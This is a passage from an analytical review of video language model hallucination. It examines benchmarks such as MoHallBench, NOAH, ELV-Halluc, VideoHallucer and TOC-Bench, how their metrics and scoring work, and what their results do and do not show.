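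They tested ten open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, considerably weaker than the leading models of 2026. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of them:

| Model | Objects: real actions | Objects: false actions | Scenes: real actions | Scenes: false actions | Neighbouring: real actions | Neighbouring: false actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception-LM-8B | 79.8 | 50.8 | 86.1 | 73.3 | 87.3 | 41.9 |
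| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.5 | 50.5 | 88.6 | 61.3 | 81.2 | 34.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 83.6 | 38.7 | 91.7 | 55.5 | 89.0 | 23.5 |
| VideoLlama3-7B | 89.9 | 29.5 | 92.0 | 52.0 | 91.9 | 28.0 |

The best of the ten models did no better than guessing on false actions that an object suggests, and all ten did worse than guessing on neighbouring actions. VideoLlama3 had the best score for real actions in all three tests but one of the lower scores for false actions in two of them, so recognizing real actions well doesn't guarantee that a model will reject false ones.

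The multiple-choice questions isolate the effect of co-occurrence better. Each question about an object offers the real action, a statistically likely false action, a random false action with the same object, and "none of these". All ten models chose the likely false action more often than the random one, on average 21.7% of the time against 11.3%. For scenes, the averages were 14.7% and 5.4%. Both wrong answers refer to the same clip, so poor image quality can't easily explain the difference.

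Chen and colleagues also checked whether a stronger association causes more errors, using Qwen3-VL-8B. They sorted the object questions into four groups by how common the false action is for the object. From the least common group to the most common, accuracy was 57.3%, 55.2%, 25.0% and 22.9%. For scenes, it fell from 66.2% to 48.6%. The co-occurrence explanation predicts this pattern. However, the object groups are small (the percentages fit 48 clips in each), and few objects have one action as dominant as sitting is for chairs, so a handful of objects may account for much of the drop. Also, if the people who labelled Charades sometimes left out an action as ordinary as sitting, some of the "false" actions really happened.

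The results for PMI were less consistent. Among false actions that were common for their object, Qwen3-VL scored 67.3% on those with the highest PMI, 21.9% on the middle group and 30.3% on the lowest. For scenes, accuracy fell steadily as PMI fell, from 66.6% to 41.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a generic action such as picking something up fits almost any clip, while the model needs clearer visual evidence to accept a specific one. If they are right, most invented actions are more generic than "playing tennis" on a tennis court, which is a memorable but atypical example.

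More frames did not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues raised the number from 2 to 32, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on real actions rose from 31.9% to 74.5%, but its accuracy on false ones fell from 73.8% to 47.9%. The model had become more likely to report an action whether or not it had happened. In the multiple-choice version, it chose the likely but false action 33.1% of the time with 2 frames and still 29.7% with 32.

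Chen and colleagues held more of the picture constant by taking two similar-looking clips from the same video, only one of which shows the target action. Given the clip without it, Qwen3-VL still chose that action 78.6% of the time, although "none of these" was an option. The other options were random actions, so the target was the only wrong answer that suited the scene.

The other test uses 11 sporting events with a predictable ending, such as a diver entering the water, and cuts each clip before that ending. Qwen3-VL invented the ending more often when it saw more of the dive. It correctly recognized that the ending was missing 80.4% of the time after seeing the first tenth, 5.9% after seeing half, and almost never after seeing 70%.

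A question that mentions an expected action can lead a model to make an error it would rarely make in its own description. When models described the cut clips freely, the share of descriptions that included the missing ending ranged from 5.7% for Tarsier2, an open model built for detailed video description, to 66.8% for Qwen2-VL. But when a question named the ending, Tarsier2 wrongly confirmed it for about 52% of the clips.

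## How errors spread through a sequence, and how story coherence adds events

An invented action can lead to more errors, because a model chooses each new word based partly on what it has already written. After "the robot arm is cooking", the most likely continuations are about cooking. Papers often call this accumulation of errors the snowball effect.

### How one error leads to another

Suppose a model writes a false word, $\tilde{y}_k$, at position $k$. It then chooses every later word from

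$$P(y_t \mid V,\, y_1,\dots,\tilde{y}_k,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The video $V$ can still guide the description back towards the truth, but the false word encourages further errors, and ordinary generation has no step for deleting it. *MM-Snowball* (2026), a study of conversations about a single image, describes the same process across several answers. A model tends to treat its earlier answers as true, so one wrong answer makes later errors more likely.

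Training may add to the problem. A captioning model usually learns by predicting the next word of a correct text, but in use it continues its own text, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Ullah and Mohanta found in 2022 that it was not a significant problem for video captioning within a single domain, but the captions were short, so errors had little room to spread.

A long description will contain more errors than a short one even if one error doesn't make later ones more likely. Suppose a description has ten sentences, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 1. If the chance rises to 30% for every sentence after the first error, the expected number is about 1.7. But the chance of at least one error is 65% in both cases, because the rate rises only after the first error. A score that counts descriptions with at least one error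 therefore can't detect whether errors accumulate.

To test directly whether an early error leads to later ones, researchers could give a model the same images with either a true or a false opening sentence and compare what it writes next. The evidence from Mementos and from You et al. is less direct.

### Falling recall on Mementos

Wang and colleagues argue that a model has to work out a story frame by frame, so an early mistake distorts the rest. On daily-life sequences, GPT-4V's and LLaVA-1.5's recall of both objects and behaviours fell as episodes got longer, with length measured by the number of behaviours in the reference description. They take this as a sign of a pronounced snowball effect.

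Recall can fall even when a model invents no more actions. For example, if a model lists six actions and three of them match the reference, its recall is 50% when the reference contains six actions and 25% when it contains twelve. Precision would measure invention more directly, but longer references bias it upward because they give each of the model's words a better chance of matching something.

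An early mistake may also cause some omissions. In one home video, a child pushes a box along a hallway and later pushes it back, but the model's description ended when the child reached the living room and the adult left. Wang and colleagues suggest that, after a false action, a model may treat the episode as finished. They similarly explain why, after describing the robot arm as cooking, the model never mentioned that the arm moved the pot. If they are right, accumulating errors would lower recall as well as precision. But a model may also stop because it has written a paragraph of the usual length.

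Another robot recording shows more clearly how a model's first interpretation can persist. In the first image, the arm seems to be heading for a cube, but in the second it lowers towards a disc-shaped object. The model continued to treat the cube as the target and based the rest of its description on that.

Wang and colleagues name the snowball effect as a cause in 13 of the 16 failures in their appendix, including all five comics. They hand-picked these examples and diagnosed them by reading the finished text, which can't show whether one error led to the next.

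*HalDec-Bench* (2025) found that in captions of single images, wrong sentences were most frequent in second to fourth place. The first sentence tends to be general and the last is often a closing remark, while the ones between give the details. Errors could still build up over a description, which by itself would make the last sentences the worst, but a test for this has to compare sentences with similar amounts of detail.

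### Disturbing one tenth of a video at a time

You et al. tested whether errors accumulate by damaging part of the input. They divided each video from Video-MME, a general test collection, into ten equal segments, blurred one segment slightly or covered 20% of it at random, and measured how the rate of behavioural hallucination changed. Disturbing the first segment had the largest effect.

The size of the effect is unclear. The paper attributes 76.7% of behavioural hallucinations to noise in the first tenth of the frames and 42% to noise in the middle frames. These figures add up to 118.7%, so they can't be shares of one total. They may be the hallucination rates after noise was added to each part, but then the size of the increase depends on the rate for undisturbed videos. The paper describes the effect of noise in the final frames as negligible. An appendix table also has mislabelled figures,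 which is another reason to replicate the study.

Even if the ranking is right, errors building up in the text are only one possible explanation. The opening of a video often introduces the people and the setting, so damage there may remove more information. In the standard design, the tokens of later images can also draw on those of earlier ones, which would let a disturbance spread before the model has written anything. If blurring the end has no effect, the model may make little use of the final frames.

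Moving the same footage to different positions would help separate these explanations, because the content would stay constant while its position changed.

### Frames, events and words

A study by You and colleagues also found that hallucination rates were higher for videos of 2 to 10 minutes than for those under 2 minutes, and higher still for longer videos. A longer video usually gives the model more frames, shows more events and leads to a longer description, and any of these could cause the increase. Huang and colleagues treat length as a condition that affects how severe hallucinations are, not as a type of hallucination, because the same mistakes also occur in short videos.

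The researchers came closer to isolating the effect of the number of frames when they sampled the same videos at one, two and three frames per second. Hallucination rates still rose with more frames, although the events were the same. However, the researchers measured the share of responses that contained a hallucination, and a model may write more when it receives more frames, giving it more chances to hallucinate. The comparison therefore needs descriptions of equal length.

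Yes/no questions have one-word answers, so errors cannot accumulate in the text. If mistakes still become more common with more events, the cause must lie in how the model processes the video or the question.

### NOAH: adding a clip from another video

Lists of objects and actions can't show whether a model invents an event to make a story coherent. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *NOAH* by inserting out-of-place clips into videos. They use the term "narrative prior" for a model's tendency to favour a coherent storyline over what the video shows. In one of their examples, BLIP-3-Video, a small open model, invented an event to connect separate scenes of a resort commercial. In another, its description of a vacuum cleaner commercial left out a noise meter that interrupts the story.

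The benchmark starts with 1,000 videos of human activities, each with at least four separate events. Lee and colleagues inserted a clip from another video, between an eighth and a half as long as the original. They varied two things:

- Position: before the first frame, at the midpoint or after the last frame.
- Similarity: the most similar, the median or the least similar of the candidate clips, as measured with CLIP, the image-and-text model that FactVC builds on.

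Three positions and three levels of similarity give nine versions of each video, or 9,000 composites in total. The composites last 199 seconds on average and contain about six events each.

A model describes each composite, and GPT-4o splits the description into events and compares them with the reference events. An event here is an action together with its participants, so a wrong shirt colour doesn't count. The caption hallucination rate (CHR) is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated event, and the caption omission rate (COR) is the share that omit at least one event. Three further measures count events within each caption:

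$$\text{EHR}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{H_c}{E_c}\qquad
\text{EOR}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{M_c}{O_c}\qquad
\text{IEOR}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{m_c}{I_c}$$

$C$ is the set of captions. Each caption $c$ describes $E_c$ events, of which $H_c$ are hallucinated. It omits $M_c$ of the $O_c$ events in the original video and $m_c$ of the $I_c$ events in the inserted clip. If a caption describes five events, one of them hallucinated, and omits one of the four original events and the only inserted event, its EHR is 0.20, its EOR is 0.25 and its IEOR is 1.

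These are the results for six of the 15 models, in percent:

| Model | Frames | CHR | EHR | COR | EOR | IEOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video-LLaVA | 8 | 76.6 | 52.4 | 99.9 | 78.2 | 85.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 8 | 70.9 | 27.8 | 97.9 | 48.3 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 128 | 67.0 | 22.3 | 92.8 | 37.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 128 | 70.5 | 24.7 | 93.5 | 39.3 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o | 128 | 49.4 | 13.6 | 86.4 | 26.3 | 40.1 |
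| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 44.2 | 9.7 | 56.8 | 15.3 | 19.1 |

The two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, hallucinated less than every open model, but 44% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's captions still contained an invented or misreported event. Making Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger did not improve its captions. These results are from 2025, and much newer models now exist.

Gemini may have a small advantage, because Lee and colleagues used an older Gemini model to add detail to the references. When they repeated the scoring with that older model as the judge, the results agreed very closely overall with those from GPT-4o as the judge, but the two closed models swapped places on CHR, with 47.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41.4% for GPT-4o. As in Mementos, the judges compared only texts, so some true events will count as hallucinations.

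#### Does the story cause the errors?

The table is not enough to answer this, because models also hallucinate in ordinary videos. Lee and colleagues compared captions of the original videos and the composites, using three open models. The models received eight frames from each original, and the same eight plus one from the inserted clip for the composite. The share of hallucinated events rose slightly, from 48.3% to 52.3% for Video-LLaVA, from 46.3% to 47.9% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 24.9% to 26.6% for LLaVA-OneVision. For Video-LLaVA, the rate rose in 33% of the captions but fell in 28%.

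The effect on omissions looks larger. LLaVA-NeXT-Video left out 68.4% of the inserted events when it was given the clip alone and 83.0% when the clip was part of a composite. Lee and colleagues conclude that models disregard the clip to keep the story coherent. But the model was given eight frames of the clip in the first condition and only one in the second, which may explain the increase. Using eight frames of the clip in both conditions would show whether it does.

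The results by similarity are also ambiguous. LLaVA-OneVision made more errors when the added clip closely resembled the rest of the video, although an unrelated clip should need the most smoothing over to fit the story. The model may have fitted the similar clip into the story, or it may just have confused two similar scenes. Video-LLaVA was more sensitive to the clip's position, and it hallucinated more and omitted more of the original events when the clip came at the end.

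That finding doesn't fit a simple account in which early frames always matter most. Lee and colleagues also compared the probabilities for each word of the description with and without the inserted clip:

$$D_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y_t \mid V_o)\,\|\,p(y_t \mid V_c)\big)$$

$V_o$ is the original video, $V_c$ is the composite, and $D_t$ is zero if the clip makes no difference to word $t$. For Video-LLaVA, a clip at the end of the video changed the early words of the description more than the later ones. The model writes word by word, but it receives all the frames before it starts, so the end of the video can influence the opening of the description. Wang and colleagues' account of a model working through a story frame by frame is therefore misleading, at least for Video-LLaVA.

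#### Plausible events that never happen

The questions in NOAH give better evidence that a plausible story misleads models. For the narrative questions, people wrote 306 events that would fit the video but don't occur in it. The existence questions instead use absent events drawn at random from other videos. In both tests, a model gets credit only if it also answers a matching question about a real event correctly. A third test asks whether the inserted event came before or after its neighbour. The table gives the percentage of pairs answered correctly:

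| Model | Existence | Narrative | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.0 | 53.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 93.7 | 79.6 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o | 70.3 | 47.1 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6 | 66.8 | 59.7 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B nearly always rejected a random event but often accepted one that suited the story. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o and almost absent for Gemini. It doesn't measure the effect of plausibility alone, because the real events also differ between the two tests. It also doesn't separate the influence of a particular story from the general associations between settings and actions that MoHallBench measures. A better control would pair each invented event with one that is equally common in the same setting but doesn't continue the story.

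GPT-4o scored below 25% on order, the score expected from guessing on pairs of questions, which suggests that it often gave the same answer to both questions in a pair.

### ELV-Halluc: the right detail in the wrong event

A model can also correctly recognize something in a video but attach it to the wrong event. *ELV-Halluc* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this semantic aggregation hallucination (SAH). In its example, a news presenter holds some paper during the first story and a Starbucks cup during a later one. A model makes this error if it says the presenter held the cup during the first story.

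The benchmark for such errors uses 200 videos, each with several clearly separate events on one topic, such as news stories or goals in a match. The videos average 11 minutes. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted a caption for each event, and people corrected it. GPT-4o then made two false versions of each selected caption. In one true caption, LeBron James dribbles past Marreese Speights. The "in-video" version replaces Speights with Shaun Livingston, who appears in another event of the same video. The "out-video" version replaces him with Kevin Durant, whom none of the captions mention.

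The model has to say whether each caption is completely correct. It gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the true caption and rejects the false one. Both false captions can mislead a model that sees badly or relies on expectations, but only the in-video version can mislead it by using content from elsewhere in the video. Lu and colleagues therefore use the difference in accuracy to estimate the share of errors that come from mixing up events:

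$$\text{SAH ratio}=\frac{\text{OutAcc}-\text{InAcc}}{1-\text{InAcc}}$$

Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 14.4% of the in-video pairs and 22.0% of the out-video pairs right, a difference of 7.6 points. That difference is about 9% of the model's 85.6% failure rate on in-video pairs. The table averages accuracy over Lu and colleagues' four kinds of altered content: visual details, objects, actions and general statements such as "Team A is leading".

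| Model | In-video pairs correct | Out-video pairs correct | SAH ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.4% | 22.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.0% | 34.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.7% | 55.5% | 9.8% |

Gemini's accuracy isn't comparable with the other models' because it drafted the captions. A low SAH ratio can also mislead. GPT-4o has one of the lowest, but only because it failed almost everything, and a model that always answered "yes" would score zero on both accuracy and the ratio. Guessing would give 25% accuracy on each set of pairs. Several models scored well below that, which means they often gave the true and the false caption the same answer. By the SAH ratio, mixing up events accounts for less than a tenth of every tested model's failures.

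The ratio is more useful for comparing conditions within one model. In the four models that Lu and colleagues examined, it rose with the number of events but had no consistent relationship with the video's length. This is some of the clearest evidence that the number of events matters more than length. The rise can't be due to errors building up in a description, because the answers are a single word. But videos with more events may differ in other ways, and the researchers did not add or remove events from the same footage.

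Visual details, which change quickly, had the highest ratio, followed by actions and objects. General statements had the lowest.

The supplement to the published version, *ELV-Halluc* (2026), supports the idea that these errors involve timing. Across models, better SAH ratios correlated at 0.74 with better ability to locate when an action happens in a video, but at only 0.10 with scores on a general test of video understanding. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in-video captions also shifted attention further away from the correct part of the video than out-video captions did, mainly in the last third of the model's layers.

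*EVA* (2026) reports a ratio of 5% for a video agent (a model trained to work through a video in several steps), compared with 8.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### An advertisement in the middle

The events in ELV-Halluc share a topic, so similar scenes may be easy to confuse. Chew, Honcharenko and colleagues (2026) tested unrelated material in *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models* by inserting short advertisements into long videos. They asked models, for example, whether the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was having McDonald's in a documentary interrupted by a McDonald's commercial. As a control, they asked about ramen, which did not appear in the video.

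On average, the 11 open models wrongly answered yes to 26.5% of the questions that mixed the two sources and 12.2% of the control questions. The difference is the better estimate of mixing, because some models answer yes too often whatever the question. Phi4-Multimodal was wrong on 62.8% of the mixed questions and 40.9% of the controls, while Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on about 3.5% of each. An agent using GPT-5.5, a stronger closed model, was wrong on 5.1% of the mixed questions and 2.4% of the controls. People made no mistakes on a small sample.

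A low error rate can partly reflect caution. Qwen3-VL-8B also denied 19.6% of the true statements in this test, and the GPT-5.5 agent denied 15.7%.

In another version, Chew and colleagues joined five short action videos and varied the distance between the two videos that a question combined. Models mixed up these videos more often when they were closer together, while errors on the control questions changed less. Mixing therefore depends on the videos' positions as well as on the total amount of material a model has to handle.

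### When more frames help

You and colleagues found more hallucinations with more frames, but Lee and colleagues found fewer. These are the NOAH results, as the percentage of a caption's events that were hallucinated:

| Model | 8 frames | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 43.1 | 38.2 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 36.7 | 33.7 | 32.5 | 21.5 |
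| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 27.8 | 24.3 | 22.4 | – |

The table seems to mix figures from the two judges. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's 8-frame figure matches the one from the Gemini judge, and LLaVA-OneVision's matches the one from GPT-4o, so only the trend within each row is meaningful.

The two studies' different measures may explain much of their disagreement. Suppose extra frames lead a model to describe ten events instead of four, and its errors rise from one to two. The share of hallucinated events falls from 25% to 20%, but the description is more likely to contain at least one error. The models and videos also differ, so this is only a possible explanation.

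Adding frames also reduces some errors more than others. For most models in ELV-Halluc, more frames raised both accuracy and the SAH ratio, meaning the models made fewer errors overall but a larger share of them came from mixing up events. When Chew and colleagues increased the number of frames given to Qwen3.5-9B from 8 to 256, the model denied fewer true statements but got no better at keeping the advertisement separate from the main video. Chen and colleagues used 32 frames in MoHallBench because performance usually peaked between 16 and 32.

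The best number of frames also depends on the model. *Beneath the Scores* (2026) tested two models of the same size with 16, 32 and 64 frames. VideoMind's overall score rose from 74.8% to 79.0%, while Video-R1's fell from 81.1% to 64.1%. Nearly all of Video-R1's loss came from two types of question. On questions about relations between objects, its score dropped from 72% to 4.5%, which looks more like a breakdown in how the model answers than a gradual build-up of errors.

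## Benchmarks that ask questions about motion, order and duration

A vague description such as "someone is in the kitchen" doesn't show whether a model can tell an opening drawer from a closing one. Many benchmarks for motion, order and duration therefore consist of questions with fixed answers, which may be yes or no, one of several options, or the correct order of a list of events.

### What a fixed answer gains and loses

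*VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for preferring yes/no questions to descriptions. Scores for descriptions vary with the prompt and the length of the text, measures such as CHAIR need complicated hand-written rules, and a language model that judges descriptions can hallucinate. Anyone can check a "yes" or "no" against an answer key and get the same score.

Because researchers choose the questions, these benchmarks miss inventions that nobody anticipated. A question can also suggest an event that the model might not have mentioned otherwise. In MoHallBench, for example, Tarsier2 confirmed endings that the videos didn't show, though it rarely invented such endings in its own descriptions. But Rawal (2025) argues in *ARGUS* that language models are often better at checking a statement than at writing freely, so good answers don't guarantee good captions. Huang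 and colleagues add that models may find the right answer from a question's wording without using the video.

Wang and colleagues checked whether their kind of question agrees with caption scores, using LLaVA-1.5 and 100 photographs. Accuracy on the questions correlated at 0.48 with how much of each picture the captions covered, but only at −0.14 with CHAIR, which counts invented objects. They conclude that questions are a reliable alternative to captions. The second figure doesn't support this, because with 100 images a correlation that small could easily be chance. Because the test used photographs, it also couldn't measure whether the two methods agree about the order of events.

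### Why researchers score questions in pairs

On a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, a model that always says "yes" gets 50%, the same as one that guesses. Paired scoring, which NOAH and ELV-Halluc also use, distinguishes these models by giving credit only if a model gets both the "yes" question and the "no" question in a pair right.

Suppose a model ignores the video and says "yes" with probability $p$ every time. Its expected scores are

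$$\text{single questions}=\frac{p+(1-p)}{2}=50\% \qquad\qquad \text{pairs}=p\,(1-p)\le 25\%$$

A model that picks "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability has $p=0.5$ and gets 25% of the pairs right, while one that always answers "yes" gets none right.

On VideoHallucer, the early open model Video-ChatGPT correctly answered 92.8% of the questions about real content but only 10.4% of the misleading ones. Its average over single questions was 51.6%, and its paired score was 6.4%.

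Scoring questions in pairs also lowers the scores of good models. If a model is right 80% of the time on each question and its errors are independent, it gets both questions right in 64% of pairs. Some of its failures may be real events that it wrongly denied, so this score doesn't mean that the model hallucinates 36% of the time. Papers need to report accuracy on each half of the pair separately.

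### VideoHallucer: two questions about one video

VideoHallucer has 948 videos and 1,000 question pairs. The pairs are divided equally among five categories: objects and their relations, time, small details, true facts that the video doesn't contain, and false statements. The last two categories share their basic questions, so the benchmark has only 1,800 different questions.

One pair of questions in the *VideoHallucer* dataset is about a cooking video. The basic question is whether, based on the video, we should drain off the fat and transfer the meat to a bowl when making beef tacos. The misleading question is whether we should fill the taco shells and add sour cream, cheese and lettuce. This is a normal final step in making tacos, but the researchers cut it from the video, so the correct answer is "no". A model that answers "yes" may have overlooked the words "based on the video" and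 given ordinary cooking advice.

The time category has 75 pairs about which of two events came first, 75 about which lasted longer, and 50 about whether an event happened at the beginning or the end. To keep the answers clear, Wang and colleagues left a gap of at least a tenth of the video's length between the two events in an order question. In a duration question, one event lasts at least twice as long as the other.

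These are some of the 2024 results, in percent:

| | Basic questions | Misleading questions | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 90.0 | 88.8 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 74.2 | 53.3 |
| PLLaVA-34B | 90.8 | 50.8 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.6 | 42.3 | 37.8 |
| Video-LLaVA | 95.1 | 20.3 | 17.8 |

GPT-4o had the best paired score, even though the other three models did better on basic questions. It accepted far fewer false statements, but it also rejected about a quarter of the true ones.

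In the time category, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 18.5% of the pairs correctly. That is below chance, so it must often have given the same answer to both questions in a pair, as GPT-4o did on NOAH's order questions. In one comparison of 11 models that did not include GPT-4o, the best score for time with ordinary prompting was 28%.

### VidHalluc and MHBench: one question about different videos

Unlike VideoHallucer, *VidHalluc* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) keeps the question the same in each yes/no pair and changes the video. For example, it asks whether "the prominent action in the video" is a certain action, first about a video that shows that action and then about one that shows something else. A model that answers from the text alone will give the same answer both times and get no credit. On VideoHallucer, it could earn credit by guessing which of two statements sounds more plausible.

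The benchmark has 5,002 videos and 9,295 questions, 8,250 of them about actions. The rest cover two other tasks:

- Order (600 questions): the model sorts two actions, such as "cleaning the sinks" and "placing a bottle with blue liquid". In that video, the bottle comes first.
- Scene changes (445 questions): the model reports whether the setting changes and, if so, names both settings, as in "from a hallway to a bedroom".

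Software generated the questions, and nine people then checked them all and corrected 1,045. The table gives results from 2024:

| | Actions, yes/no pairs | Actions, multiple choice | Order | Scene changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.1 | 93.3 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o | 81.2 | 91.0 | 82.0 | 71.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 64.0 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 50.0 | 83.8 | 26.2 | 65.1 |
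| Video-LLaVA | 26.8 | 64.5 | 27.2 | 29.6 |

The first three columns are percentages of correct answers. The last is a composite score, with 60% based on detecting whether the scene changed and 40% on how close in meaning the model's names for the settings are to the correct ones.

Li and colleagues attribute the higher multiple-choice scores to the chance to compare several actions. That probably helps, but part of the difference arises because a pair requires two correct answers and a multiple-choice question requires only one.

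VideoLLaMA2 and Video-LLaVA scored about 27% on order, although guessing the order of two actions would give 50%. Across the models, nearly half of the wrong answers left out an action rather than reversing the two, which the instructions allowed if a model detected only one.

Another limitation is how Li and colleagues chose the video pairs. They looked for pairs that CLIP, the image-and-text model, rates as very similar but DINOv2, a purely visual model, rates as different. These pairs expose models that rely on the general topic, but the two videos may differ in ways unrelated to movement. *No Place to Hide* (2026), a benchmark whose video pairs have controlled backgrounds, makes a similar criticism of earlier tests, including VidHalluc.

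*MHBench* (Kong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) controls the movement more closely. Its 1,200 videos cover 20 kinds of action and come in sets of three: the original, the opposite movement and an incomplete version. For example, one video might show a person opening a drawer, the second closing it, and the third starting to pull but stopping. The drawer appears in all three, so recognizing it doesn't help a model tell them apart.

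The best MHBench score in Huang and colleagues' survey is 65.2%, for VideoChat2 with Kong and colleagues' correction method. An overall score like this is hard to interpret without a breakdown by type of video. If a test asked "Does the person open the drawer?" about all three videos, a model that always answered "no" would be right two thirds of the time.

### HAVEN: sorting errors by cause

A model might answer a question about a video wrongly because it relies on its expectations, because the question is confusing, or because it lacks the necessary ability. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding*, try to distinguish these causes with HAVEN, a benchmark of 6,497 yes/no, multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Based on its subcategory counts, about 71% of the questions concern content that conflicts with what a model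 learned in training. Another 9% have no valid answer because the question doesn't fit the video or the options, and the model should say so. The remaining 20% test abilities that models often lack, mainly counting. A typical mistake is to report four cars when there are three.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 16 models:

| Model | Conflict with training: events | No valid answer: events | Lacking ability: objects | All questions |
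| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valley-Eagle-7B | 63.5 | 15.1 | 57.4 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.8 | 62.1 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.3 | 8.7 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.9 | 17.3 | 45.4 | 48.3 |

Valley-Eagle, a small open model, came first because most questions are of the type it handled best. If the three causes were weighted equally, GPT-4o-mini would lead with about 60% to Valley-Eagle's 48%. Valley-Eagle failed on about four in five of the questions that have no valid answer, a weakness that is hard to see in its overall score.

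The categories describe the error each question is designed to provoke, which may differ from the cause of a model's wrong answer. A model that reports four chairs around a table with three may have miscounted, or may have answered four because tables often have four chairs. To find the cause, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by showing three chairs in a less familiar arrangement.

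Gao and colleagues also wrote versions of the same question with different correct answers, and used them to calculate a "bias score" that measures inconsistency. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the best bias score but an accuracy of only 46.9%. A model can be consistently wrong, so this measure can't replace paired accuracy.

### TOC-Bench: following one object

The benchmarks above mostly ask about whole events. *TOC-Bench* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether a model can follow a particular object as it moves, disappears behind something and returns. It has 2,323 questions about 1,951 videos, which average 29 seconds.

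To write the questions, Chen and colleagues used software to track each object's position and applied fixed rules to identify events from the tracks. A language model polished the wording, and people checked the final questions against the videos. In one video, an apple comes back into view four times, but most models counted two. One question asks what state a woman is in when a brown pouch reappears. The pouch never reappears, but most models described the woman anyway.

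The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "False premise" covers questions about an object that isn't in the video or an event that never happens.

| | All | Did it happen? | How many times? | How long? | Order of three or four events | False premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 89.3 | 94.5 | 84.0 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 89.5 |
| Guessing | 30.4 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 25.0 |
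| GPT-5.5 | 47.1 | 68.9 | 18.3 | 44.6 | 24.8 | 42.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.0 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 30.1 | 22.9 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.9 | 56.2 | 18.7 | 40.1 | 17.1 | 47.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43.8 | 48.9 | 19.7 | 39.7 | 17.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.2 | 35.6 | 12.3 | 17.6 | 11.4 | 25.4 |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score but did worse than Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.3 on questions with false premises. The difference comes from questions about absent objects, where GPT-5.5 recognized the false premise in 31.7% of cases and the other two in about 60%. On questions about events that never happened, all three scored between 47% and 51%.

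These models were among the strongest available in spring 2026, so the gap between them and people is striking. Two features of the test probably widen the gap.

First, the models received 32 still frames, while the people had the video. The videos last up to 90 seconds, so the frames can be almost three seconds apart. The tracking software worked at three frames per second and could record an object as hidden after only two frames. An apple can therefore vanish and return between two consecutive frames that a model receives.

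Second, Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B to remove easy questions. They discarded any question that it answered correctly from the text alone, from the frames in both their original and a shuffled order, or often enough from single frames. This removed 60.7% of the 45,527 candidates. The filter is a sensible way to remove shortcuts, but it also removes questions that the model answered correctly by luck or because of a bias toward certain answers. If Qwen3-VL-8B tends to guess "2" on counting questions, the filter will have removed many questions whose answer was 2. Other models with the same bias would then score below chance on counting, as all the models in the table did.

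Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may make the test harder for Qwen models. It may also make the test harder for other models that behave similarly. The results show that following objects is hard for these models, but 47% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.5 would be right about an ordinary video.

### How far apart are the best scores?

Huang and colleagues' April 2026 survey lists a representative best score for each benchmark. GPT-4o scores 91.9% on EventHallusion and 81.2% on VidHalluc, and Gemini 1.5 scores 37.8% on VideoHallucer. Huang and colleagues conclude that models do well on some tasks but struggle with detailed reasoning about time.

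The table in the VideoHallucer paper that gives the 37.8% also lists a higher score, 53.3% for GPT-4o. The other two figures cover only part of their benchmarks: 91.9% leaves out EventHallusion's descriptions, and 81.2% is for VidHalluc's yes/no action pairs.

The scoring rules differ too. EventHallusion scores each yes/no question separately, while the other two figures are for pairs of questions. GPT-4o averages about 75% on single VideoHallucer questions. If its errors on VidHalluc were independent, 81.2% of pairs correct would correspond to about 90% of single questions correct ($\sqrt{0.812}\approx0.90$). Scored by single question, GPT-4o would get roughly 92% on EventHallusion, 90% on VidHalluc and 75% on VideoHallucer. The difference between the first two almost disappears, and the gap between EventHallusion and VideoHallucer shrinks from 39 points to 17.

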